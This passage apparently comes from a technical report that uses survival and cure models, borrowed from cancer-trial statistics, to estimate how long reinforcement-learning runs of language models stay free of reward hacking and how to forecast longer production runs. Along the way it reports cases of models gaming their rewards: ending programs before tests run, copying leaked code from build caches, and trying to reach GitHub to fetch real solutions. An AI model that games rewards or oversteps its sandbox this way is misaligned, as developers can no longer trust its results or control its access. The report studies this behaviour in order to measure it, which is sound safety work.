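Assuming the wrong hazard shape can produce a wrong estimate of the immune fraction even with unlimited data. Suppose the gamma frailty model above is true, so that no run is immune, and someone fits a mixture with a constant hazard for susceptible runs. A mixture that matches the true curve at steps 200 and 400 has an immune fraction of 35%, and the two curves differ by at most about four percentage points before step 400. With ten runs, the standard error of S(t) is around 16 points in the middle of the curve, so nobody would notice the poor fit.

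Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a medical example of the same problem. Othus and colleagues fitted cure models to six cancer trials at an earlier and a later follow-up. Some estimates of mean survival changed meaningfully between the two follow-ups, in an unpredictable direction.

*Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2018) makes a weaker assumption, that the late part of the survival curve for susceptible runs follows a power law. Each time run length doubles, the share of runs that start hacking is then a fixed fraction of the share in the previous doubling. If 20% of runs start hacking between steps 100 and 200 and 10% between steps 200 and 400, that fraction is one half. Later doublings should add 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of another 10%. If 40% of runs have not hacked by step 400, so that S(400) is 0.40,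 the immune fraction would be 0.40 minus 0.10, or 0.30.

This method needs many onsets late in the runs. With ten runs, three onsets in the first interval and one in the second would give an immune fraction of 0.35. If one of those three had come in the second interval instead, the ratio would be 1 and the series would have no finite sum. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom used samples of 1,000 in their simulations.

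### Testing whether q is zero

A likelihood ratio test compares the best fit with q free against the best fit with q = 0. The test statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood, is 10.0 for the Weibull model above and 0.36 for the constant-hazard model. Statisticians usually compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% critical value is 3.84.

That distribution is wrong here because q cannot be below zero. If q is truly zero, random variation would make a negative q the best fit about half of the time, but the model does not allow negative values, so in those cases the estimate and the test statistic are both zero. In large samples, the correct reference distribution is therefore zero with probability one half and chi-squared otherwise, which lowers the critical value from 3.84 to 2.71. Using 3.84 would give a false-positive rate of 2.5% instead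 of 5% and would miss some real immune fractions.

With this correction, the same ten runs give a p-value of 0.0008 under the Weibull model and 0.27 under the constant-hazard model. Ten runs are too few to rely on a large-sample distribution, so it would be safer to simulate many sets of ten runs from the fitted model with q = 0 and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. But even a perfectly calibrated p-value would only show that a Weibull curve without immune runs fits badly. It would not rule out the model with 40% slow runs, which also has q = 0 but which the test does not include.

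Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe a test that uses only the final height of the estimated survival curve. Maller and colleagues warn that a curve ending above zero suggests immunity but does not establish it. When all runs stop at the same step, the curve ends above zero if at least one run has not hacked by then.

### When follow-up is long enough

Maller and Zhou showed in the 1990s that the final height of the curve estimates the immune fraction only if follow-up covers the whole range of times at which a susceptible individual could have the event. If all runs stop at step T, this means that no susceptible run could first hack after T. S(T) then equals the immune fraction q, and the share of clean runs is a sound estimate of it. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom restate the theorem that the estimate converges to the right value if and only if this condition holds; otherwise, the estimate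 is too high.

The condition is about the unobserved part of the curve, so researchers look for signs of it in the observed part. The usual sign is a long plateau at the end, with many clean runs and no new onsets. In small samples, short plateaus often arise by chance, and long ones can too. If no runs are immune and six of ten have hacked by step 400, the chance that all six did so in the first 200 steps is 5% with a constant hazard and 25% in the gamma frailty model.

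Maller and Zhou's tests make this more precise by counting the onsets of reward hacking in a period that ends at the last onset and is as long as the plateau after it. Many onsets in that period, followed by none during the plateau, suggest that all the susceptible runs have already hacked. The null hypothesis is that follow-up is insufficient, so a small p-value supports an immune fraction.

Their first version, the α test, calculates the p-value as (1 − N/n)^n, where N is the number of onsets in the stretch, including the last one, and n is the number of runs. In the invented example, the plateau lasts 200 steps and the stretch before it contains all six onsets, so the p-value is 0.4¹⁰, or 0.0001. Three onsets among five runs would give 0.01 if all three came in the first half. The test is known to indicate sufficient follow-up too often.

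*Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2021) derives a better reference distribution for the count. When follow-up is insufficient, the chance of k or more onsets in the stretch, not counting the last onset, is (3/4)^k in large samples. The critical value is 9.41, so at least ten onsets must precede the last one, which is impossible with only ten runs. The invented example has five onsets before the last, for a p-value of 0.24.

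This distribution assumes that individuals leave the study at different times and that few remain until the end, as happens when patients enrol over several years. Runs with a common horizon don't meet these assumptions. If onsets arrive at a steady rate near the horizon, the chance of k or more onsets becomes (1/2)^k, and five onsets give a p-value of 0.03. However, the plateau and the stretch before it now cover all 400 steps, and the rate is unlikely to be steady for that long. Under the gamma frailty model, at least a quarter of experiments with six onsets would produce the same count, compared with the nominal 3%.

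### Practically sufficient follow-up

Many survival models allow onsets at arbitrarily late steps, so Maller and Zhou's strict condition fails for them at any finite horizon. Yuen and Musta propose a looser standard, under which follow-up is "practically" sufficient if fewer than, say, 1% of susceptible individuals would have the event after the study ends. Their null hypothesis is that at least that share would. Rejecting it means that the curve's final height is close to the immune fraction, though late onsets may still be possible.

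The test assumes that the onset density, the share of all runs that first hack at each step, does not rise late in the curve. The user must also choose a step τ after which susceptible runs would almost never hack. If a share ε of susceptible runs still has to hack between T and τ, and the density never rises, the density at T must be at least about

ε(1 − S(T)) / (τ − T)

Yuen and Musta estimate the density at T and conclude that follow-up is sufficient if it is clearly below this value.

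With T = 400, S(T) = 0.4, τ = 4,000 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about one onset per 600,000 runs per step. At that density, ten runs would produce 0.003 onsets on average in their last 200 steps, so observing none is no evidence that the density is lower. By a simple count, it would take about 9,000 runs with no onsets in those steps to show with 95% confidence that the density was below the threshold. Yuen and Musta's estimator uses the data more efficiently, but not enough to make ten runs adequate.

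The choice of τ is also a problem in principle. The experiment should establish whether clean runs might hack between steps 400 and 4,000, or much later, but the test requires an answer in advance. A larger τ makes the test more cautious, and the threshold falls to zero as τ grows without limit.

In one of Yuen and Musta's examples, 1,233 women with breast cancer were followed for up to 29 years. With a tolerance of 1%, the test did not show that follow-up was sufficient. With a tolerance of 2.5%, it showed sufficient follow-up if τ was 30 years but not if τ was 40. Their simulations used samples of 250 to 1,000. They warn that the test wrongly indicates sufficient follow-up more often than intended when samples are small, most observations are censored and few individuals are susceptible. They found the same problem with the older tests.

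### Judging follow-up from a fitted model

RECeUS, a procedure by Selukar and Othus, has no formal null hypothesis. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe it in a tutorial that also recommends expert judgement and a look at the plateau before any calculation. The user first fits several parametric models with and without an immune fraction, then compares them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. If a cure model wins, the user calculates

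r = S_u(T) / S(T)

RECeUS accepts the cure model if the estimated immune fraction is above 0.025 and r is below 0.05. In the earlier mixture with q = 0.3 and S_u(400) = 0.14, r is 0.35, so follow-up would be too short. The invented example would pass easily, with an estimated immune fraction of 0.40 and r practically zero. Its AIC is 79.7 for the Weibull cure model and 87.7 for a Weibull curve without immune runs (lower is better). RECeUS assumes that one of the fitted families has the right shape, but the usual list of families does not include a mixture of fast and slow runs.

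The tutorial also includes a transplant study of 48 patients. The full 1.6 years of follow-up gave little evidence for a cure fraction, but when Mudunkotuwa and colleagues ended follow-up at one year, the evidence supported a cure model. They suspect that events were recorded differently after active monitoring ended at one year. Even so, the case shows that a shorter record can look like better evidence of immunity.

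*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite null hypothesis, that follow-up is sufficient. The test subtracts the immune fraction in a fitted Weibull mixture from the final height of the survival curve. A large positive difference suggests that some susceptible individuals have not yet had the event. The test assumes that the Weibull mixture is correct.

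The smallest samples that Silva-Resende and colleagues simulated had 100 individuals. In the hardest case for estimating an immune fraction, 21% of susceptible individuals would have had the event after the longest possible follow-up. The test detected this in 64% to 77% of samples of 100. When 3% would have had the event that late, the test detected it in only 32% to 42% of samples. These rates are optimistic because the researchers gave the test the true shape and scale of the Weibull curve.

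Their framework also estimates how long follow-up should be. At a constant hazard of 0.0049, 99% of susceptible runs will have hacked by step 940. But when Silva-Resende and colleagues estimated all the parameters from 100 individuals, 75% of them immune, the answers were very unstable when follow-up was short. Estimates of one target, whose true value was about 2.1 time units, averaged 6.2 with a standard deviation of 19.8.

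### Ten runs under each method

The table applies each method to the invented example, except for Yuen and Musta's test, which needs far more runs.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Main assumption | Result for the ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α test | Follow-up is insufficient | Large sample | Sufficient (p = 0.0001) |
| Maller and colleagues | Follow-up is insufficient | Large sample, varied stopping times | Not shown to be sufficient (p = 0.24) |
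| Yuen and Musta | At least 1% of susceptible runs have yet to hack | Onset density does not rise late; a chosen τ | Too few runs |
| RECeUS | None | One of the fitted families is right | Cure model accepted |
| Silva-Resende and colleagues | Follow-up is sufficient | Weibull mixture is right | Not rejected (difference near zero) |

Three of the five methods would let an experimenter report an immune fraction of about 0.40. The model in which 40% of runs are slow but every run eventually hacks fits the same data almost as well. None of the published simulations described here used fewer than 50 individuals, so there is no evidence that any of these methods is reliable with five or ten.

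With so few runs, a well-calibrated test will rarely reject its null hypothesis, so the conclusion depends on which null the experimenter chose. When in doubt, Yuen and Musta recommend taking insufficient follow-up as the null, because wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up leads to false conclusions about the immune fraction. This is the better default for claims that a training run is safe from reward hacking.

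Pooling runs from several recipes would give larger samples but can hide which recipe most needs longer runs. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, show that follow-up can be sufficient for a whole population but too short for one group within it. Suppose that half of the susceptible runs have a hazard of 1 in 50 per step and the other half, from a different recipe, have a hazard of 1 in 100. At step 400, 0.9% of all susceptible runs have not yet hacked, which meets the 1% standard, but the figure for the slower recipe alone is 1.8%.

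## How far apart are the forecasts for a longer run?

Suppose four of ten runs are clean at step 400, and none of those four starts reward hacking when trained to step 800. The share of runs with this recipe that would still be clean at step 4,000 could be anything from almost none to 40%, depending on the survival model. This example simplifies the extension that Wong and colleagues ran. It assumes that the number of new hacking runs is known and that the learning rate stays high enough for a clean run to learn the exploit.

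### Three models and one extension

The three models below all match the first fact exactly, with S(400) = 0.40.

If the hazard is constant, a clean run has a 40% chance of staying clean for another 400 steps. The chance that all four clean runs reach step 800 without hacking is therefore 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, and S(4,000), the share of runs still clean at step 4,000, is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%.

In the earlier gamma frailty model, with k = 2 and L = 0.00656, S(t) is 1/√(1 + 2Lt), which gives

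S(800) = 1/√11.5 = 0.295

S(4,000) = 1/√53.5 = 0.137

S(40,000) = 1/√526 = 0.044

The chance that all four clean runs stay clean to step 800 is (0.295/0.40)⁴, or 30%.

In the third model, 40% of runs are immune and every susceptible run has hacked by step 400. The four clean runs must then all be immune, so they are certain to stay clean.

| Model | Chance that all four stay clean to step 800 | New runs clean at step 4,000 | New runs clean at step 40,000 | Chance that a run clean at step 800 is clean at step 4,000 |
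|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2.6% | 0.01% | Practically 0% | 0.07% |
| Gamma frailty, k = 2 | 30% | 14% | 4% | 46% |
| Cure model, q = 0.40 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

A new 4,000-step run would probably reward hack under all three models. The chance is 60% under the cure model, 86% under gamma frailty and over 99.9% under a constant hazard. A developer deciding whether to start such a run may therefore not need to know which model is right. The choice of model matters much more to someone who wants to continue a run that is still clean at step 800.

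The extension's result is 39 times as probable under the cure model as under a constant hazard, and refitting the hazard doesn't help much. The best single hazard is 0.0014 if we use only whether each run had hacked by step 400 and the fact that the clean runs stayed clean through step 800. At that hazard, 57% of runs should have been clean at step 400, and still only 0.4% would be clean at step 4,000.

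The ratio between the cure model and gamma frailty is only 3.4 to 1, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of k, because S(400) is a single number and can't determine both k and L. With k = 10, the chance of no new onset rises to 76%, and 32% of runs have not hacked by step 4,000 and 25% have not by step 40,000, although every run eventually does.

Some cure models also fit the extension less well. In the earlier mixture with q = 0.3 and a constant hazard for susceptible runs, some runs that are clean at step 400 are still susceptible, and four runs that are clean at that step have a 38% chance of all staying clean to step 800. The extension favours any model in which few clean runs hack between steps 400 and 800, whether or not it includes immune runs.

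### A limit on the hazard

It is possible to limit the hazard without choosing among these models, by assuming only that it is constant from step 400 onward. Four runs of 400 steps each make 1,600 run-steps. If the hazard is h, the chance of no onset in that time is

exp(−1,600h)

The 95% upper limit on the hazard h is ln(20)/1,600, or about 0.0019 per step. At that hazard, the chance of seeing no onset in 1,600 steps is 5%, and at any higher hazard it is smaller.

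This limit is only slightly below the original constant-hazard model's 0.0023. At a hazard of 0.0019, a run that is clean at step 800 has about a 0.25% chance of still being clean at step 4,000, so the extension doesn't rule out that nearly every run will hack by then.

More generally, after n run-steps without an onset, the 95% lower limit on the chance that one clean run lasts another m steps is

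0.05^(m/n)

With n = 1,600, the limit is 83% for the next 100 steps, 50% for the next 370 and 5% for the next 1,600.

If the four runs have different hazards, the limit of 0.0019 applies to their average. The formula overstates the clean runs' risk of hacking if the hazard falls after step 800, and understates it if the hazard rises. A rise is possible, because hacking in Wu and Tang's runs declined for a period before it took over.

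### How cure models have done in cancer trials

Medical statisticians make similar forecasts. Health agencies, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), need to estimate how much longer patients will live with a new treatment, but the trials have usually followed patients for only a few years. Researchers can often check these forecasts later, when the trial reports longer follow-up.

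One of the best results for cure models comes from ZUMA-1, a trial in which 101 people with lymphoma received their own immune cells after genetic modification. Vadgama, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Survival for Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, fitted models to data from at least 12 months of follow-up and compared the models' forecasts with survival at 48 months, when about 44% of patients were alive. Every model without a cure fraction predicted too few survivors. The worst, a standard Weibull model, was 33.5 percentage points too low, while the largest overestimate by any cure model was 8.3 points. There was also a medical reason to expect a plateau, because patients who don't respond to this treatment relapse quickly.

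The choice of curve for the uncured patients still mattered. With an exponential or lognormal curve, the 12-month cure models predicted too few long-term survivors, and their forecasts fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the later data after about two years. With more data, all the mixture cure models gave similar forecasts.

In *Survival Extrapolation in Cancer Immunotherapy*, Bullement, Latimer and Bell Gorrod tested survival forecasts for ipilimumab, an immunotherapy for melanoma, by fitting models to data with at least three years of follow-up and checking them against five-year data. The only two that came close were a mixture cure model that used death rates in the general population and the model from NICE's original assessment, which used data from a patient registry. Their forecasts diverge considerably after year five, and the five-year data can't show which is better. Similarly,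 a survival model that correctly predicts hacking up to step 800 could still be badly wrong about step 4,000.

Other comparisons are less favourable to cure models. *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up*, by Othus, Bansal and colleagues, compares early and later cure models for the six cancer trials mentioned earlier, all in leukaemia. The early models gave higher estimates of mean survival than the later ones in four trials, a lower estimate in one and nearly the same estimate in the last.

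In *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit*, Monnickendam tested 13 models on early results from trials of immune-checkpoint inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ipilimumab. Of 271 forecasts, 184 were lower than the survival later observed. Models without a cure fraction often underestimated survival. The two cure models didn't have this bias, but their results varied so much with the chosen formula that Monnickendam recommends against fitting them to immature data.

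The choice of formula can even determine whether an early estimate is too high or too low. Green, Kurt and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*, used 60 months of data on 945 melanoma patients and repeated the analysis as if the trial had stopped at 12 or 30 months. They compared each early estimate of the cured share with the same model's 60-month estimate. With a lognormal curve for uncured patients, the early estimates were too high for all three treatments and fell as follow-up grew. With an exponential curve, the 12-month estimates were too low. Green and colleagues note that at 12 months nobody could have known which curve to believe. Some disagreement remained even with 60 months of data. An earlier analysis that they cite put the cured share for ipilimumab between 16% and 26%, depending on the curve.

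The lognormal model's forecasts were too optimistic for melanoma and too pessimistic for lymphoma, so one can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction.

Green and colleagues got steadier results by analysing deaths together with disease progression, which happens earlier, and assuming that similar shares of patients avoid each. This gave accurate estimates of the cured share at 12 months with exponential curves, but the early estimates were still too high with lognormal curves.

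Cure models tend to forecast better when there is independent reason to believe in a cure. *General Population Mortality Adjustment in Survival Extrapolation of Cancer Trials* used six years of data on Swedish women with a type of breast cancer to forecast survival over 15 years. For stage II cancer, models with a cure fraction came closest to the later data. For stage IV, where a cure is less plausible, models without a cure fraction did best.

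Cure models probably performed better in these medical trials than they would at forecasting reward hacking. Several of the trials tested immunotherapies, for which researchers already expected a group of long-term survivors. In the trials with stated dates, the later data also covered at most five times the early follow-up period. A forecast from step 800 to step 4,000 is a fivefold extension too, but a forecast to step 40,000 is fiftyfold.

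### Reporting a range

The simplest way to report an uncertain forecast is to give each plausible model's result and how well that model predicted the extension. In the example, the models forecast that between 0.01% and 40% of new runs will be clean at step 4,000, or between 14% and 40% without the constant-hazard model.

That range reflects only the choice of model. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for S(400) is 0.12 to 0.74, and carrying both ends forward to step 4,000 gives these ranges:

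| Model | Clean at step 4,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0% to 5% |
| Gamma frailty, k = 2 | 4% to 33% |
| Cure model, all susceptible runs hacked by step 400 | 12% to 74% |

These intervals use the step-400 results alone.

It's better to report forecasts from several models, even when one fits the early data closely. *survextrap* (2023), which describes software for survival forecasts, compares three models that fitted five years of trial data about equally well but whose differences became more apparent over 20 years. The software can also let the hazard change after the last observation, so the forecast doesn't depend on the last observed trend continuing forever. For training runs, that would mean allowing the hazard to rise or fall later.

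### Reporting a weighted average

Some analysts combine the models into one forecast. *The use of registry data to extrapolate overall survival results* (2019) averages two survival curves:

S(t) = W₁S₁(t) + W₂S₂(t)

The weights add up to one, and the analysis uses several sets of them to test how much the choice affects the results. In Bayesian model averaging, the analyst gives each model a prior weight, then updates it according to how probable the data are under that model. *Sticky Manifold Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo for Bayesian Model Averaging* (2026) uses this approach to estimate mean survival over 30 years from four years of data on 810 leukaemia patients.

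In the example, suppose that the three models start with equal weights. All three match S(400), so only the extension changes the weights. Multiplying them by 0.026, 0.30 and 1 and rescaling gives 2% for constant hazard, 22% for gamma frailty and 76% for the cure model. The average forecast for step 4,000 is then

0.02 × 0.0001 + 0.22 × 0.137 + 0.76 × 0.40 = 0.33

This is a simplified calculation, because a full Bayesian analysis would also average over the possible parameters of each model.

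The result depends heavily on the starting weights. If the cure model starts with 10% and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to 24%. The effect is larger for very long runs, because both proper models eventually contribute nothing and the average levels off at the cure model's updated weight times 0.40. That is 30% with equal starting weights and 16% with the second set. Any weight on a cure model gives the average a floor above zero, so an analyst who reports the average should explain that the floor comes partly from a prior belief in immunity.

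The average can also mislead when applied to several runs at once. With equal starting weights, a run that is clean at step 800 has a 79% chance of being clean at step 40,000. Treating the four runs as independent gives a 39% chance that all four stay clean. The correct figure is 76%, because all four are immune if the cure model is right. A developer who wants to continue several clean runs needs the separate forecasts as well as the average.

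### Stating how far the forecast reaches

A report can also state the step beyond which the data no longer support a useful forecast. The zero-onset formula puts one such limit at step 1,170. If the hazard does not rise, a run clean at step 800 has, with 95% confidence, at least an even chance of still being clean at that step. Beyond it, the lower bound on that chance falls below one half, and a more optimistic forecast requires further assumptions about the hazard.

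Another possible cut-off is what medical researchers call the time to cure. Silva-Resende and colleagues cite Boussari and colleagues, who define it as the earliest time at which a surviving patient has a 95% chance of belonging to the cured group. For training runs, that is the step at which q/S(t) reaches 0.95, which is about step 775 in the mixture with q = 0.3 and a hazard of 0.0049 for susceptible runs. An experimenter could use this to say when a clean run is probably immune, but only by assuming that immune runs exist. In a gamma frailty model q is zero, so there is no such step.

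Both limits apply only if training continues with the same recipe. A larger production run usually changes the recipe too, which may change the survival curve from the first step onward.

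## What differs between a short experiment and production training?

Even if we knew which survival model is right for Wong and colleagues' easy programming problems, the answer would apply to a small model, 992 problems and one exploit. Production training involves a larger model, many kinds of task and an unknown number of exploits, and staff may change the recipe during the run. Training steps may not be comparable between the two settings either.

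### Steps and rollouts as clocks

Whether a model finds an exploit depends on how many rollouts it has produced, and the exploit's takeover depends on how many updates have reinforced it. For example, an exploit might appear in one rollout in 100,000 and then need another 80 updates to take over. A forecast measured in training steps therefore fails if the number of rollouts per step changes.

| | 256 rollouts per step | 2,048 rollouts per step |
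|---|---|---|
| Average wait for discovery | 391 steps | 49 steps |
| Takeover | 80 steps | 80 steps |
| Average onset | Step 471 | Step 129 |
| Rollouts by onset | 120,000 | 264,000 |

Using the small run's average of 471 steps to predict when the large run starts hacking gives an estimate more than three times too late. Converting to rollouts makes the estimate too early instead, because the large run produces 120,000 rollouts by step 59, less than half the number of steps it took to start hacking.

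Assuming a fixed 80 updates is a simplification. It is roughly right if the larger run uses more problems per step, because each hack then makes up a smaller part of the update but there are proportionally more hacks. If the larger run instead samples more rollouts per problem, a lone hack gets a larger advantage, and takeover should also be faster. Larger batches also average out some of the luck that makes repeated runs differ, so if luck kept some small runs from hacking, nearly all of the larger runs might hack, or nearly none.

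*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training system that drops every group of rollouts with identical rewards and keeps sampling until it has 1,024 rollouts from groups whose rewards differ. It sampled 1,393 rollouts per step on average, 36% more than it trained on. This filter removes problems that the model always solves, so the updates concentrate on problems where an exploit could still earn extra reward.

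The weights being updated also differ. Wong and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, a small set of weights added to the model. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, updated every weight of its coding model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). So 400 updates may not change a model by the same amount under both methods.

### The size of large runs

Developers of commercial models seldom publish the length of their training runs, but several papers give figures for large ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each. That makes 5.3 million rollouts, which is 52 times as many as in one of Wong and colleagues' runs and more than a quarter of the 19.3 million in all 325 runs in Deng and colleagues' collection.

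*Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *SCALECUA* (2026) describe training models to operate a computer through its screen. Both allow up to 1,000 updates, but they use very different numbers of rollouts.

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Maco-RL* that training on agent tasks, in which a model takes a long series of actions, typically lasts weeks or months. Yet by step 270 of one run's first stage, their model had learned from only about 69,000 rollouts.

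| Run | Updates | Rollouts per update | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, programming | 400 | 256 | 102,400 |
| Zhang and colleagues, first stage | At least 270 | 256 | At least 69,000 |
| *SCALECUA* | Up to 1,000 | 256 | Up to 256,000 |
| *Qwen-CUA*, final run | 1,000 | Up to 2,048 | Up to about 2 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million |

For runs as long as R1-Zero's, the earlier gamma frailty model predicts that 8.5% would remain free of reward hacking if the risk depends on the number of training steps, and 6.0% if it depends on the number of rollouts. The cure model predicts 40% in both cases. The choice of survival model matters much more here than the choice between steps and rollouts.

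*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a far shorter experiment than Wong and colleagues', training models to reward hack in 24 steps with a batch size of four. Its test cases are deliberately incorrect, so honest solutions have little chance of earning as much reward as exploits. Such an experiment can produce hacking without much compute, but it gives little idea of how long a model would take to hack when honest work also earns reward.

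### Ten exploits instead of one

Suppose that a training run offers ten exploits, that 60% of runs are immune to each, and that immunity to one is independent of immunity to the others. The share of runs immune to all ten is

0.6¹⁰ = 0.006

or about 0.6%. For half of the runs to be immune to all ten, the immune fraction for each exploit would have to be 93%.

Production training may offer many more exploits than a short experiment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 of its own training environments, each of which combines tasks with the software that runs and scores them. In every environment, either a model had reward hacked during real training or a review had found that a model could. If a run faced 80 exploits and had an independent 99% chance of being immune to each, it would have only a 45% chance of being immune to all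 of them.

These figures describe whether a run eventually hacks, not how soon. If ten environments share the rollouts equally, each exploit gets a tenth as many attempts per step, so the run could discover exploits at the same overall rate as with one environment. A mixed run might show no more hacking by step 400 than a single-environment run and still have a much smaller chance of never hacking.

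The 0.6% could be much too low if immunity has shared causes. Suppose that early honest success gives half of the runs a 95% chance of immunity to each exploit, while the other half have a 25% chance. The average is still 60%, but about 30% of runs are immune to all ten. If the same runs were immune to every exploit, the share would be 60%. The share could also be zero, because three exploits that each took hold in 40% of runs could together affect every run.

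Only causes that vary between runs have this effect. Every run of a recipe starts from the same model, so the model's influence is already included in the 60%.

Learning one exploit can also make a model more likely to use others. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 0.04 to 0.41 after training on the number puzzles. This spread makes hacking worse once it has begun, but it doesn't change the share of runs that never start hacking, because a model has to learn one exploit before that can make others more likely.

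### What raises the hazard during a long run

Developers often add environments during training, and each addition may contain a new exploit. Zhang and colleagues started with 11,086 tasks, then added 10,452 more, including a new type that required building software features. In one early run, models found copies of the original code in build folders and software caches. Hacks made up 12.33% of all rollouts on the new type of task and 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

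A steady supply of new environments can turn a cure model, in which some runs never hack, into a proper one, in which all runs eventually do. Suppose that a developer adds an environment every 400 steps and that each has an independent 10% chance of eventually making the run hack. After ten additions, 35% of runs would never hack in any of them, and after fifty, only 0.5%. If the additions continued indefinitely, the immune fraction would fall to zero, even though it is 90% for each environment.

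The supply of training environments is growing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's gains to larger and better automated production of training data and environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and reward hacks and faulty configurations had begun to appear faster than they were fixed.

The way a system picks tasks can also help an exploit take over. Zhang and colleagues' system gives a previously solved task the sampling weight

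w = exp(−(s − 0.25)² / 0.125)

where s is the model's latest success rate on it. If one of eight rollouts passes by hacking and the rest fail, s is 0.125 and the weight is 0.88. A task that the model always solves has a weight of 0.011. Within this pool, the system would therefore choose the hacked task about 79 times as often, giving the exploit repeated chances of reinforcement. Cursor also shifts training towards harder tasks in later stages, so honest success may not become as common as it would on a fixed set.

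As a model becomes more capable, it may find exploits it couldn't find before. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers at step 8,200, and the model's performance jumped. A 400-step experiment would have ended long before that change. Cursor's model Composer 2 improved both on average and in how often it solved a problem at least once in several attempts. Cursor takes this as a sign that training widened the range of correct solutions the model could reach, and the same process could widen the range of exploits.

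*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small test of a method for preventing reward hacking, found no hacking, but its runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The lack of hacking may be partly due to how little the model had learned, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

Direct evidence that more reinforcement learning leads to more hacking is less clear. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretrained base. The paper considers this strong evidence of an association, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the comparison as only suggestive and declines to infer a general effect of scale. This caution is reasonable, because one pair of models cannot show how hacking changes with the length of a run.

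Long runs also use settings that weaken possible barriers to reward hacking. *Frontier Learning* (2026) added measures to prevent entropy collapse only to its 500-step runs. Keeping a model's output varied may also keep rare exploits available. DeepSeek replaced the reference model in R1-Zero's KL penalty with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep pulling the model back to its starting point. Small shifts towards an exploit could then accumulate.

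In production training, the learning rate may never fall to near zero. Qwen-CUA, for example, was trained at a constant rate. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to write weather reports, a second stage starts from the first stage's model but resets the optimiser, the part of the program that turns reward signals into weight changes. If a new stage also restores a higher learning rate, a model that had almost stopped changing can again learn an exploit.

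### Exploits that earlier training has taught

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied programming environments from Anthropic's production training. These contained exploits, such as ending the program before the tests ran, that an earlier production model could have found but did not. The researchers taught a model about the exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on invented documents. Reinforcement learning then led to widespread hacking. The earlier model's not hacking was therefore no evidence that the environments were safe for a model with different prior training.

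*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a similar result with four smaller models. After training on invented documents about the testing software, all four learned to hack, although the prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started hacking later than the others and did so less often. The two GPT-OSS models described earlier did not hack after similar preparation, so such knowledge isn't always enough.

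Production training can pass exploits from one stage to the next without anyone intending it. DeepSeek used selected answers from one stage of R1's training to fine-tune the model before the next stage of reinforcement learning. If some of those answers were undetected hacks, the model could start the next stage having already learned an exploit, as in *Countdown-Code*.

### What lowers the hazard

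As a model improves, honest work earns reward more reliably, so an exploit gains less over honest work on the same tasks. A rare exploit also gets less of a boost relative to common successes if advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, and Cursor does not divide them. In a group of sixteen, a lone success then receives 1.9 times the advantage of a success in a group where half succeed, compared with 3.9 times with the division.

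Developers also repair environments. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked code they had found and protected the test files from changes. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configurations, and returned them to training only after fixing them. Some flaws still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

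A fix makes one exploit less likely but may leave others. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model, removed information that would have let the model look up the real solutions in code repositories. In later stages of reinforcement learning, the model began trying to reconnect to GitHub, the website that hosts the original code, or to download the missing history by other means. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

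When developers can't repair a reward, they can limit how long they use it. DeepSeek found that longer training on a reward based on predicted human preferences could lead to hacking. It used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

### Halted runs and rewritten histories

Developers may stop a run when they see signs of hacking. This protects the model but distorts estimates of how long runs go without hacking, because standard survival methods assume that a run stopped early had the same risk of hacking later as the runs that continued. A run stopped for suspicious behaviour probably had a higher risk.

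Suppose that 40% of runs would reach onset by step 400, but developers halt a random half of those runs just before onset. If an analyst treats the halted runs as censored, the estimated hazard is half the true hazard at every step. The estimate of S(400), the probability that a run has not reached onset by step 400, is then √0.6, or 0.77, instead of 0.60. If developers halt nine in ten, the estimate rises to 0.95. Counting each halt as an onset would correct the error if every warning was right, but would overestimate hacking if some were false alarms.

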